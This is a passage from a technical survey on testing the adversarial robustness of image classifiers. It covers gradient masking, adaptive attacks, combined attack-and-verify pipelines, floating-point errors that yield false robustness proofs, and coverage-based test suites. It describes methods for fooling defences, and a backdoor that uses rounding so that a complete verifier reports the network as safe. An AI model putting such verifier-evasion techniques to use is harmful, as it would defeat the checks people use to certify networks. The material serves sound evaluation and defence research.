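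Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network at each run. A gradient from one run reflects only that run's random choices, so the attack averages gradients over many runs to estimate the gradient of the average loss. It uses this estimate to search for an image that fools the defence across its random choices.

Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence processes an image through many repeated computations, for example by optimising it before classification. Backpropagation through so many steps can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by searching over another variable z, which a smooth function h turns into an image h(z). They chose h so that the defence's processing leaves h(z) unchanged, which means the attack doesn't need a gradient through those steps.

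They tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood an attacker with full access to the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the nine relied on one of these three effects. Athalye and colleagues fully defeated six and partly defeated the seventh, within the budgets that the original papers had chosen:

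| Defences | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| six with masked gradients, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | 0% to 9% |
| one with masked gradients, on MNIST | 55% |
| adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 47% |
| a related form of adversarial training, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.015 | 15% |

The first row excludes the benefit of adversarial training, which some of the papers had combined with their defence. Only the last two defences did not mask gradients, and the later one still lost most of its accuracy. A network can therefore have useful gradients, which make a test more reliable, without being robust.

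Masking can also occur in methods that aren't designed to disrupt gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, cites evidence that TRADES, an established robust training method, masks gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. It also describes a re-examination of defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise step by step. Earlier tests had overstated the strength of these defences by using faulty gradients and evaluating each image on a single random cleaning. The defences remained vulnerable even with a majority vote over several cleanings.

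### Adaptive attacks

Each of the three remedies requires the attacker to know how the defence works. An attack designed for a specific defence is called an adaptive attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others, under which testers should use adaptive attacks, try a diverse set of attacks and check that the attacks have converged. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence, but it is a fixed package, so it cannot adapt to a defence that its designers never saw.

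Sabre, a more recent defence, was originally evaluated without an adaptive attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of code was enough to break it. The original evaluation included several attacks, but many were nearly identical and all relied on gradients. It also reported 30% accuracy for a PGD-trained network at ε = 0.3, when the correct figure was above 90%, which made this established defence look far weaker than it was.

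Athalye and colleagues point out that attackers have an advantage in these disputes because they need only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. The failure of one adaptive attack doesn't prove that the next will fail, and only a verifier can rule out every attack on a given image within a given budget.

### Signs that a search has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

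- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the image entirely, so every classifier should fail. In the two-pixel network, PGD started from x0 finds no failure at any budget, while random guesses at ε = 0.15 find one about once in 54 tries. The last three signs would all expose this problem. Sabre's published results showed the first sign, since accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM.

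These signs can show that a search has failed, but a search can also fail without producing them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. They objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some masked gradients produce none of them. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning when they published the list.

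Researchers still rely on such checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that attacks on its defence became more successful with more steps and larger budgets, and treats this as evidence against masking. Popovic and colleagues' objection applies here too. Random sampling is also a weak check on a real network. The MNIST image of an eight has 784 pixels, so random guesses are very unlikely to land in the one corner of the search space that contains the failure.

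An attack can also fail because of poor settings or a faulty implementation, even when nothing is wrong with the gradients. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes these causes from masked gradients and checks for known problems with a set of diagnostic tests called the indicators of attack failure. The tests examine how the attack ran, so they can reveal faults that are not visible in a single accuracy figure.

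In 2025, Cinà and colleagues examined how reliable robustness tests are and identified three recurring problems. Papers evaluate attacks on different networks with different measures of success. Software libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. Some attacks use extra restarts or tuning that their competitors don't get. They trace the large differences between versions of Auto-PGD to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crash under certain conditions or mix up the numbering of the labels. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires robustness from high-risk AI systems, so a weak attack could help an unsafe classifier pass.

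### Attack first, then verify

An attack can settle a vulnerable image in a fraction of a second, so it makes sense to run it before a verifier. A typical test of one image goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the unaltered image. If the label is wrong, the image already counts as an error.
2. Run an attack. If it finds an adversarial example, stop.
3. Compute a fast bound on the margin. If it is positive, the image is robust.
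4. Otherwise, branch until the verifier finds a failure, completes a proof or runs out of time.

On Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.4, the first two steps would settle 39% of the images. The verifier would then find failures that the attack missed on 976 of the others.

Several tools described by Ladner and colleagues follow this order. NNV first looks for failures by running the network on a fixed number of samples, then applies increasingly precise analyses that need more computation. Agate runs an attack and a verifier in parallel. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, with no assumptions about its architecture. It spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs and refines the most promising ones. It found 355 failures on the 11 benchmarks it entered.

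SuperSimple stops after the third step. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline, partly to show how much a non-expert could achieve with simple methods and an ordinary computer. It searches for failures with PGD. In the 2026 competition it found 1,007 failures, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182.

A short search found most of the failures that any tool found, but the difference of 175 doesn't measure how many PGD missed. The organisers count 17 benchmarks for SuperSimple and 24 for α,β-CROWN, so some of the missing failures may be in benchmarks where SuperSimple had no results. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which leaves less time for restarts on large networks. Neither total includes failures that every tool missed. The organisers also recorded 14 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for SuperSimple and one for α,β-CROWN.

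### Letting each method guide the other

An attack can also help a verifier on images where it has already succeeded. If the goal is the minimum distortion, an adversarial example limits how far the solver needs to look. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, built a tool called Agrify around this idea:

1. PGD finds an adversarial example, and its ℓ∞ distance sets the size of a box around the original image.
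2. The tool bounds the input of every ReLU over this box. It carries expressions such as x − y through the layers instead of plain ranges, which preserves some of the dependence between units.
3. Only the ReLUs that remain unstable get binary variables, and a mixed-integer solver looks for the smallest perturbation.

Without a known adversarial example, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier has to start from the full range of pixel values unless the user supplies a radius. Agrify was up to 69 times faster than three other complete verifiers, with especially large gains on adversarially trained networks.

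Agrify may miss the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, for two reasons. First, by default it looks only for images that the network assigns to the class with the second-highest score on the original. The result is a minimum for that class only, and a closer failure may exist in another. Second, in the researchers' worked example, the box comes from an ℓ∞ distance, but the solver minimises the sum of the pixel changes (the ℓ1 distance). As the two-pixel network showed, such a box can exclude the smallest ℓ1 perturbation.

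Bounds can also guide an attack. A gradient describes the network only at the current point, while a bound covers a whole region and can indicate where failures are possible. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) uses bounds to direct a gradient search. On three adversarially trained MNIST networks, this interval attack had an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD. The researchers also ran it from 100,000 random starting points, as Mądry and colleagues had done with PGD. The losses it found contradicted the conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

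## Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

A verifier usually proves a statement about a network that computes with real numbers. The network people run uses floating point, often with 32-bit numbers. These keep about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after almost every operation. Verifiers round too, so errors can enter both the network's answer and the proof about it.

At (0.625, 0.625), for example, the margin of the two-pixel network is exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic it comes out at about 0.00000006, because 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1 have no exact binary form. An error this small matters only when the true margin is just as small, but the way a network is written can make the error much larger. Suppose we add B = 1,000,000 to each ReLU's output and cancel it again at the end:

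m(x) = (y1 + B) − 2·(y2 + B) + B + 0.1.

In exact arithmetic nothing has changed, so the proof for ε = 0.12, where the lowest margin is 0.02, still holds. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. At the image (0.575, 0.619), y1 is 0.156 and y2 is 0.094, and adding B to either gives 1,000,000.125 after rounding. The computed margin is 0.125 − 2 × 0.125 + 0.1 = −0.025, so the network misclassifies an image that the proof covers, even though the true margin is 0.068.

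### Solver tolerances

Mixed-integer solvers also work in floating point, so they accept small violations of the constraints. For example, a binary variable only has to be close to 0 or 1. Suppose a solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero for a ReLU with u = 1,000. The constraint y ≤ u·a then allows an output of 0.01 from a ReLU that should be off. With u = 0.2, as for the second ReLU of the two-pixel network at ε = 0.15, the output can be at most 0.000002. Tight bounds therefore reduce this error as well as the solving time.

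A tolerance of this kind adds outputs that the network can't produce, so the solver may report a false failure. We can detect this by running the network on the image. A false proof comes from the opposite error, such as rounding an upper bound u slightly too low, which excludes real images. It is harder to notice because there is no image to test. Deng and colleagues explicitly assume that the mixed-integer solver is sound in their theorem that FocusBranch never certifies a false claim.

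### False proofs from a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for false proofs by MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They used small convolutional networks, adversarially trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and left the weights alone. Their method changes only the image:

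1. Take a test image that MIPVerify certifies, and darken it until the verifier is about to change its answer.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed perturbed version with the lowest margin, which should now be close to zero.
3. Change the pixels of that version by random amounts of up to 0.0000002, keeping changes that lower the computed margin, until the network returns a wrong label.

They tested 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a standard software library. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. It worked most often on Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, where it succeeded in 32 of 64 cases. In 18 cases the version from line 2 fooled the network without any random changes. Since the weights were the same throughout, a proof that accounts for rounding also has to specify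 how the computer carries out the sums.

The slack in an incomplete verifier gave some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false certificates for those. Jia and Rinard could still get false certificates from CROWN by designing the network themselves.

Someone who supplies the network can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) added a backdoor to an MNIST network that had undergone certified training. If the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can always trigger the backdoor, and the true robust error is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

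The backdoor depends on the order of addition. When the pixel is bright enough, one unit has to compute 10^17 − 10^17 + 1. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the solver adds the 1 to 10^17 first, rounding removes it even in 64-bit arithmetic, so the result is 0 and the backdoor seems never to open. A simple network built on this trick fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers the researchers tried. Such huge weights look suspicious, but the researchers could also spread them over many layers, and with 50 layers the weights need to average only about 2.

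As a defence, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. Accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and the verifier exposed the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. About half of such changes disable the backdoor instead, so they suggest that an authority could approve the changed network rather than the original. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

### Certificates for ordinary and rigged networks

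More recent work tests whether rounding also undermines looser certificates at commonly used budgets. A Lipschitz certificate uses a number L such that the margins at any two images differ by at most L times the ℓ2 distance between them. If the margin at an image is greater than L·ε, no perturbation within ε can make it negative. For the two-pixel network, L is √10 (about 3.16), so the margin of 0.3 at x0 certifies every ℓ2 budget below about 0.095, while the nearest failure is at a distance of 0.158. The check takes milliseconds, and researchers have applied it to networks with a billion parameters.

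In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so only rounding in the network itself could make its certificates false. Murray found false certificates for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only at budgets between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the networks' usual ℓ2 budgets of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, a PGD search over images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values did not refute any test image's certificate.

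PGD may have missed some adversarial examples, but on this evidence rounding hardly matters for ordinary images and honestly trained networks. Jia and Rinard's results fit this, since they had to bring each image extremely close to the point where the verdict changes.

Murray then rigged the networks with large constants that cancel, much as in the two-pixel example. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, PGD found an ordinary 8-bit image within the budget that the network labelled differently. On CIFAR-10, PGD refuted 370 certificates (7.9%). A certificate that ignores rounding is therefore weak evidence that a network from an untrusted supplier is robust.

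The execution environment can also trigger a backdoor. Murray describes backdoors by Szász and colleagues that activate only under a particular order of summation or numerical precision. A network with such a backdoor could pass a test on one computer and misbehave on another.

### The cost of including rounding

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a slightly larger budget than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the numerical error is smaller than the difference. Solvers that calculate in exact fractions would probably be too slow, and their proofs would cover only networks that also use exact arithmetic. Another option is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the numerical error completely, but the network has to be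 built this way.

Murray instead calculates how far rounding could move the margin anywhere within the budget, and requires the margin to exceed L·ε by at least that much. Running the network on the image in 64-bit arithmetic can tighten this allowance. The table shows certified robust accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. It includes ERAN, an older verifier that adds a rounding allowance to each product as it passes bounds through the network:

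| Network | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, rounding included | Murray, with 64-bit run | ERAN, rounding ignored | ERAN, rounding included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

ERAN's perturbations form an ℓ∞ box that fits inside Murray's ℓ2 ball, so the loss within each tool is more informative than the difference between the tools. The last column also makes ERAN look better than it should, because Murray counted only part of ERAN's rounding error.

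Murray's method loses little certified accuracy on MNIST but more than half on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have large norms compared with the perturbation budget ε, so the rounding allowance is large compared with L·ε. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because a network with the same architecture that recognises handwritten characters lost less than one percentage point. Both tools kept all their certified accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's method issued no certificates on the rigged networks. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop.

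Making mixed-integer verification sound for floating point has so far limited it to small images and networks. Murray describes one such verifier, FMIPVerify, which its developers tested on images of digits and clothing shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

Program verifiers, which check ordinary software, can also analyse a network written as C code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) compares eight of them on 912 problems. In one configuration, ESBMC settled 162 problems without a wrong answer and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC settled 371 correctly but reported 121 failures that don't exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring unsafe problems safe, which it did on 10 to 27 problems, depending on the configuration.

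### When a proof and a failure both count as correct

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a reported failure. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition allowed an image to violate the constraints by a small tolerance, which Ladner and colleagues explain changes the problem. For example, the two-pixel network is robust at ε = 0.1249, since the nearest failure is at 0.125. But with a tolerance of 0.001, a tool could return (0.6251, 0.6251), which is 0.1251 from the original and has a margin of −0.0004. The judges could then accept both that failure and another tool's proof that none exists.

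In 2026 the image had to satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers ran the network on it in one fixed software environment and ignored the outputs the tool reported. If the computed outputs met the failure condition exactly, the failure was correct and counted against any tool that reported a proof. If they met it only within an absolute tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the result didn't count against other tools' proofs.

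At ε = 0.125, the image (0.625, 0.625) would fall into this separate class. Its exact margin is zero, which counts as a failure in the integer program, but its computed margin is slightly positive. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline verdicts are repeatable in the fixed environment but still depend on the implementation.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the regular track:

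| Tool | Count | Explanation in the competition report |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | a late bug in the code that writes out failures |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | none |
| nnenum | 58 | none |
| SuperSimple | 14 | none |
| ACT | 10 | none |
| SobolBox | 2 | its "proofs" rest on sampling and are not sound |
| CORA | 1 | none |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | none |

Agate's developer says the bug produced invalid counterexamples and has since fixed it. The organisers credited the tool with 254 proofs and no failures. SobolBox's developer calls its proofs unsound because they rely on output ranges estimated from samples, which can be too narrow. The totals don't separate false proofs from badly reported failures, so we can't use them to work out how often verifiers certify something false. They also don't show how many errors came from rounding, and the only bug explained in the report is an ordinary programming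 mistake.

A low count is also weak evidence of soundness, because a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds the failure. SoundnessBench addresses this with its hidden failures, which PGD rarely finds. The 2026 version had 60 problems on two networks, one of them a residual network. Both networks were built from standard layers that most verifiers support. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using answers known in advance as the ground truth in future competitions.

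### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier returns a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.12, the proof needs only the two cases from the split on the second ReLU, with their lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.02 on the margin. The checker uses exact fractions to confirm that the cases cover every allowed image and that each bound follows from the constraints, so it doesn't matter how the verifier found the bounds or whether it rounded along the way. A larger network's proof can be very long because it needs an entry for every case that the search discarded.

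Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require such proofs in the competition. Exact checking would catch a solver that loses the 1 in Zombori and colleagues' backdoor, but it would not catch Murray's false certificates. The certifier that produced them was already exact and formally verified, and they were false because the network itself rounded its calculations. The proof therefore also has to include a bound on that rounding. Murray has proved the theory behind such a bound in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier that applies it is still unverified Python code.

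## Tests for cameras, detectors and whole test suites

An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change independently of its neighbours. Real-world changes usually affect many pixels together, as when a cloud darkens the scene or a bump in the road tilts the camera. The same search methods can test the effects of such changes, and can test networks that output something other than a single label, if we can express the changes and outputs in a form that the method accepts.

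### Brightness, blur and patches

The mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues also covers changes in brightness, which add the same unknown b to every pixel. On the image (0.5, 0.5), the two-pixel network fails once b exceeds 0.125, but darkening the image never makes it fail. Even with thousands of pixels, b is the only unknown in the change, so the solver only has to check the network on images along a line.

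When a camera brightens an image, white pixels stay white and the rest get brighter. If the program instead requires every pixel to stay at or below 1, a single white pixel prevents any brightening. The clipped value min(1, x + b) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x − b), so we can include clipping by adding one ReLU per pixel.

A 3 by 3 blur filter has nine unknown weights. We can require them to be nonnegative and add up to 1, and both conditions are linear.

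Patch attacks show why it is useful for the program to accept unions of polyhedra as well. An attacker can place a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions. For each position, the 75 colour values under the patch can each take any value from 0 to 1 while the rest of the image stays the same, so the possible images form a box. A verifier can check the 784 boxes one by one, and the image is robust to the patch only if all of them pass.

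### Camera movement

Camera movement, like rotation, changes pixel values nonlinearly. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, handles this by converting the movement into pixel ranges. According to Ladner and colleagues, its creators project a dense three-dimensional point cloud of an indoor scene into the image for camera positions within a small radius. The lowest and highest values of each pixel then define a box for the verifier.

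If the ranges are correct, the box contains every image that the moving camera can produce. It also contains many that the camera can't produce, because it lets each pixel vary independently. A proof that the network never fails in the box therefore holds for the real camera movement, but a failure found in the box may be on an image that the camera can't produce. To find out, we would have to search over camera positions instead of pixel values.

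The MetaRoom networks have four or six layers and sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes of object. α,β-CROWN proved that no failure was possible in 93 of the 100 problems and found failures in six, and two other tools matched it. But the camera movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres along one axis, which is much less than the width of a human hair, or 0.00025 degrees around one axis.

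Robot researchers test much larger camera movements than MetaRoom's. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) shifts a robot's camera by up to 1 mm along each of three axes and turns it by up to 1 degree around each. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which evaluates robots that handle objects, moves the camera by 12 cm and 12 degrees at its highest severity level, which is 12,000 times MetaRoom's shift and 48,000 times its rotation.

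Many small proofs could together cover a larger shift. A proof with a radius of 0.01 mm covers an interval of 0.02 mm, so 100 proofs would cover a shift of up to 1 mm either way along one axis. At MetaRoom's average time limit of about three and a half minutes, this would take less than six hours if every proof succeeded. If all six coordinates could vary, as in the robot test, the same approach would need about 6 × 10^16 proofs.

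The robot test instead gives a probabilistic guarantee, using randomly drawn camera offsets, with separate draws for calibration and testing. Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, also offer probabilistic verification. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a bound from calibration samples so that new samples satisfy it with a chosen probability. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's version can scale better to large networks and images. But these guarantees apply to randomly drawn cases, so they allow rare failures that an attacker could look for.

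### Generators in front of the classifier

We can also verify a classifier against complicated image changes by training a second network to produce them. This generator takes a few numbers that describe the change and outputs an image, which goes into the classifier. The two networks form one larger network, and the perturbation budget applies to the generator's inputs instead of the pixels.

One competition benchmark does this for shear, which slants a handwritten digit. The generator takes the original MNIST image and a code for the distortion, and the verifier must prove that the classifier is right for every code within a ball. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving the classifier right in 64 and finding a failure in the other 8. SuperSimple, the baseline that never branches, solved 61, so most of these problems are easy.

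Another benchmark uses a network to generate pictures of a vehicle ahead on the road from five inputs, one for the distance to the vehicle and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding a failure in 12. The small number of inputs probably helps, because a verifier can divide five input ranges into smaller pieces much more easily than thousands.

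Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce glare on a wet road, for example, the proof doesn't cover it. Failures also need to be checked, because an unrealistic image may have caused them.

### When the output is a set of boxes

An object detector returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds in an image, so a robustness test needs a new definition of failure. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, divides them into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes per grid cell, or 845 in total.

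The network passes if, for every allowed perturbation, at least one box still identifies the object with a confidence above a threshold τ. Let c_k(x) be the confidence of box k, and m_k(x) its score for the right class minus its best score for any other. The network then fails on an image x if

max over k of min(c_k(x) − τ, m_k(x)) ≤ 0.

This detector fails only if every box misses the object, whereas a classifier fails as soon as one wrong class scores higher than the right one. A verifier can prove the property by showing that one particular box always detects the object, but the proof may have to allow different boxes to detect it under different perturbations.

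α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 problems, and no tool found a failure in any of them. Adversarial training probably helped. The property is also fairly weak, since it doesn't rule out extra boxes around objects that aren't there. A driver-assistance system that brakes for imaginary pedestrians could still pass.

The competition's traffic-sign networks return a single label, but their structure makes them difficult to verify. To run on small devices, they restrict most of their weights to −1 and 1 and use a sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1. This function is flat except for one jump, so gradient search needs a smooth substitute for it, and a small change in its input can reverse its output.

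The benchmark tests three networks on three images each, with five perturbation budgets per image. α,β-CROWN found failures in all but nine of these 45 problems, so at least eight of the nine images must have a failure within the largest budget. The networks also misclassify unperturbed images. The most accurate one, trained on German signs, classifies 96.45% of German signs correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones.

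### Patches that work in the street

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a real sign can't control the lighting, the distance or the camera angle. A patch designed for one photograph may therefore stop working in the next. To see why, suppose that an attacker can paint the second pixel of the two-pixel image any shade, and that the light then shifts both pixels by −0.05, 0 or +0.05. The table shows the margin for two shades:

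| Painted shade | Dim light | Normal light | Bright light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| 0.76 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.42 | −0.22 |

The first shade is almost the smallest change that works in normal light, but it fails in dim light. The second shade works in all three lighting conditions.

Attackers usually search for such a patch by sampling many viewpoints and lighting conditions, then following the gradient of the average loss. Athalye and colleagues used the same kind of averaging against defences with random components. A patch that does well on average can still fail in some cases, as the first row shows. A patch usually has to change its pixels much more than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, so a certificate for that budget doesn't cover it.

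*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes a fluorescent patch intended to fool traffic-sign recognition. A recognition system has to find a sign before it can classify it, so the digital experiments cover two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and eight classifiers trained on German or Chinese signs. The detectors take images of 416 by 416 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as the reduced YOLO network takes. The competition's proofs are therefore still far from covering the detectors that such patches target.

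### How much of a network has a test suite exercised?

All these tests start from a particular image, but a developer also has to judge whether a whole collection of test images is thorough enough. Software engineers judge this by coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. DeepXplore, an early testing tool for neural networks, similarly measures neuron coverage, the share of hidden units that at least one test image switches on.

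Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, object that a few training images can be enough to reach 100% neuron coverage. In the two-pixel network, the single image (0.56, 0.56) is enough because it turns on both ReLUs. The network labels this image correctly, with a margin of 0.26.

They propose stricter measures based on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance uses for the most critical software. Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "(A or B) and C", four tests are enough:

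| Test | A | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in A, tests 3 and 4 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C. The decision differs within each pair.

Sign-sign coverage treats each unit in a neural network as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. It requires a pair of images for every connection between units in adjacent layers. Between the two images, the unit in the earlier layer must switch on or off while the others in that layer keep their states, and the connected unit in the next layer must switch too. Three hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 units have 2,860 connections between them, so sign-sign coverage takes far more tests than neuron coverage. Three related measures replace one or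 both switches with a large enough change in value. They also cover cases where many small changes in one layer together switch a unit in the next.

The strictest measure in the comparison requires a test for every possible combination of on and off states, which is impractical for a network of useful size.

### Flipping one unit at a time

Random images rarely satisfy such specific requirements. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt a technique from software testing that alternates between running a program on concrete inputs and solving symbolic constraints. For neuron coverage, their tool, DeepConcolic, works as follows:

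1. Start with one correctly classified image.
2. Run the network on every image in the suite, and find the unused hidden unit that comes closest to switching on, along with the image that brings it closest.
3. Fix all ReLUs in earlier layers to their states for that image, and require the chosen unit to be on.
4. Find the nearest image that satisfies these constraints.
5. Add it to the suite if it is close enough to an image with a known label, then return to line 2.

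Fixing the states in line 3 makes the network linear up to the chosen unit, so line 4 is a linear program if we measure distance in ℓ∞. This linear program is similar to the mixed-integer program with its binary variables already chosen. If the linear program has no solution, the unit might still switch on under a different combination of earlier states.

When the search starts from (0.5, 0.5) in the two-pixel network, only the second ReLU is unused. The linear program minimises the larger of the two pixel changes subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 1.1 and returns (0.55, 0.55), the point where that ReLU starts to switch on. The margin there is still 0.3. A slightly brighter image completes the coverage, so the search stops well before the nearest failure at (0.625, 0.625).

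Sun, Huang and colleagues solved each linear program for a small MNIST network in less than a second. For larger networks they used a gradient search instead, which starts from an FGSM step and moves the second image towards or away from the first until the required units switch.

### What the suites found

Sun, Huang and colleagues tested ten small MNIST networks, each with at least 97% accuracy. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and adversarial examples made up 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs. On the much larger VGG-16, they treated groups of units as single features and sampled 2,000 feature pairs. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on group size.

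DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage on an MNIST network, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours. Sun, Wu and colleagues counted a test as a failure if its label was wrong and it lay within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, or within 100 changed pixels, of a correctly labelled image:

| Network | Norm | Neuron coverage | Tests that were failures |
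|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 97.60% | 13.93% |
| MNIST | ℓ0 | 95.91% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 84.98% | 0.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 98.63% | 5.59% |

The closest failures changed pixels by only 1/255 in ℓ∞, or changed just one pixel.

They also used the tool to test Lipschitz constants, the limits that Lipschitz certificates rely on. A claimed constant is wrong if the outputs for any two images differ by more than it allows. For one MNIST image, a million random pairs refuted constants only up to 3.23, while the guided search refuted constants up to 10.38. Such a search can show that a certificate is false, but it can't produce a valid one.

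### Does coverage predict failures?

These results give little reason to think so. On the MNIST network, coverage was nearly the same in both norms, but the share of tests that were failures differed by a factor of 26. Sun, Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage measures under several norms. In ℓ∞, only 0.02% of the MNIST tests for sign-sign coverage, a stricter measure, were failures, compared with 13.93% for neuron coverage. The comparison isn't exact, since the sign-sign tests started from 1,000 images instead of one and targeted only some of the units.

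The ten networks tested by Sun, Huang and colleagues show a similar pattern. On one of their coverage measures, nine networks reached 100%, but the share of adversarial examples ranged from 5.0% to 15.8%. They would reply that coverage measures how thorough the tests were, while the share of adversarial examples describes the network. In their view, a network is robust if its test suite has high coverage and few adversarial examples. They also concede that how far coverage ensures correct behaviour is debatable, even for ordinary software.

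The two-pixel network shows a problem with this reply. Four images cover every combination of on and off states, which is the strictest measure of all:

| Image | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.56, 0.56) | on | on | 0.26 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | on | off | 0.30 |
| (0.45, 0.68) | off | on | 0.04 |
| (0.30, 0.60) | off | off | 0.10 |

The suite has full coverage and no failures, but the network still misclassifies (0.65, 0.65). That image has the same ReLU states as (0.56, 0.56), and the margin falls below zero partway between them. Coverage records which linear pieces the tests have reached, but robustness depends on the lowest margin within each piece. A verifier computes or bounds that minimum, and PGD searches for it without a guarantee of finding it.

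The share of failures also depends on how the tool generates its tests. A linear program that searches for the nearest image to switch a unit tends to return images close to the original, whether or not the network is robust farther away. Sun, Wu and colleagues compared their tool with DeepXplore and random testing, but not with PGD, so their results don't show whether coverage finds failures that an ordinary attack would miss. Coverage may be more useful for finding parts of a network that ordinary test images never exercise.

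### Retraining on the failures

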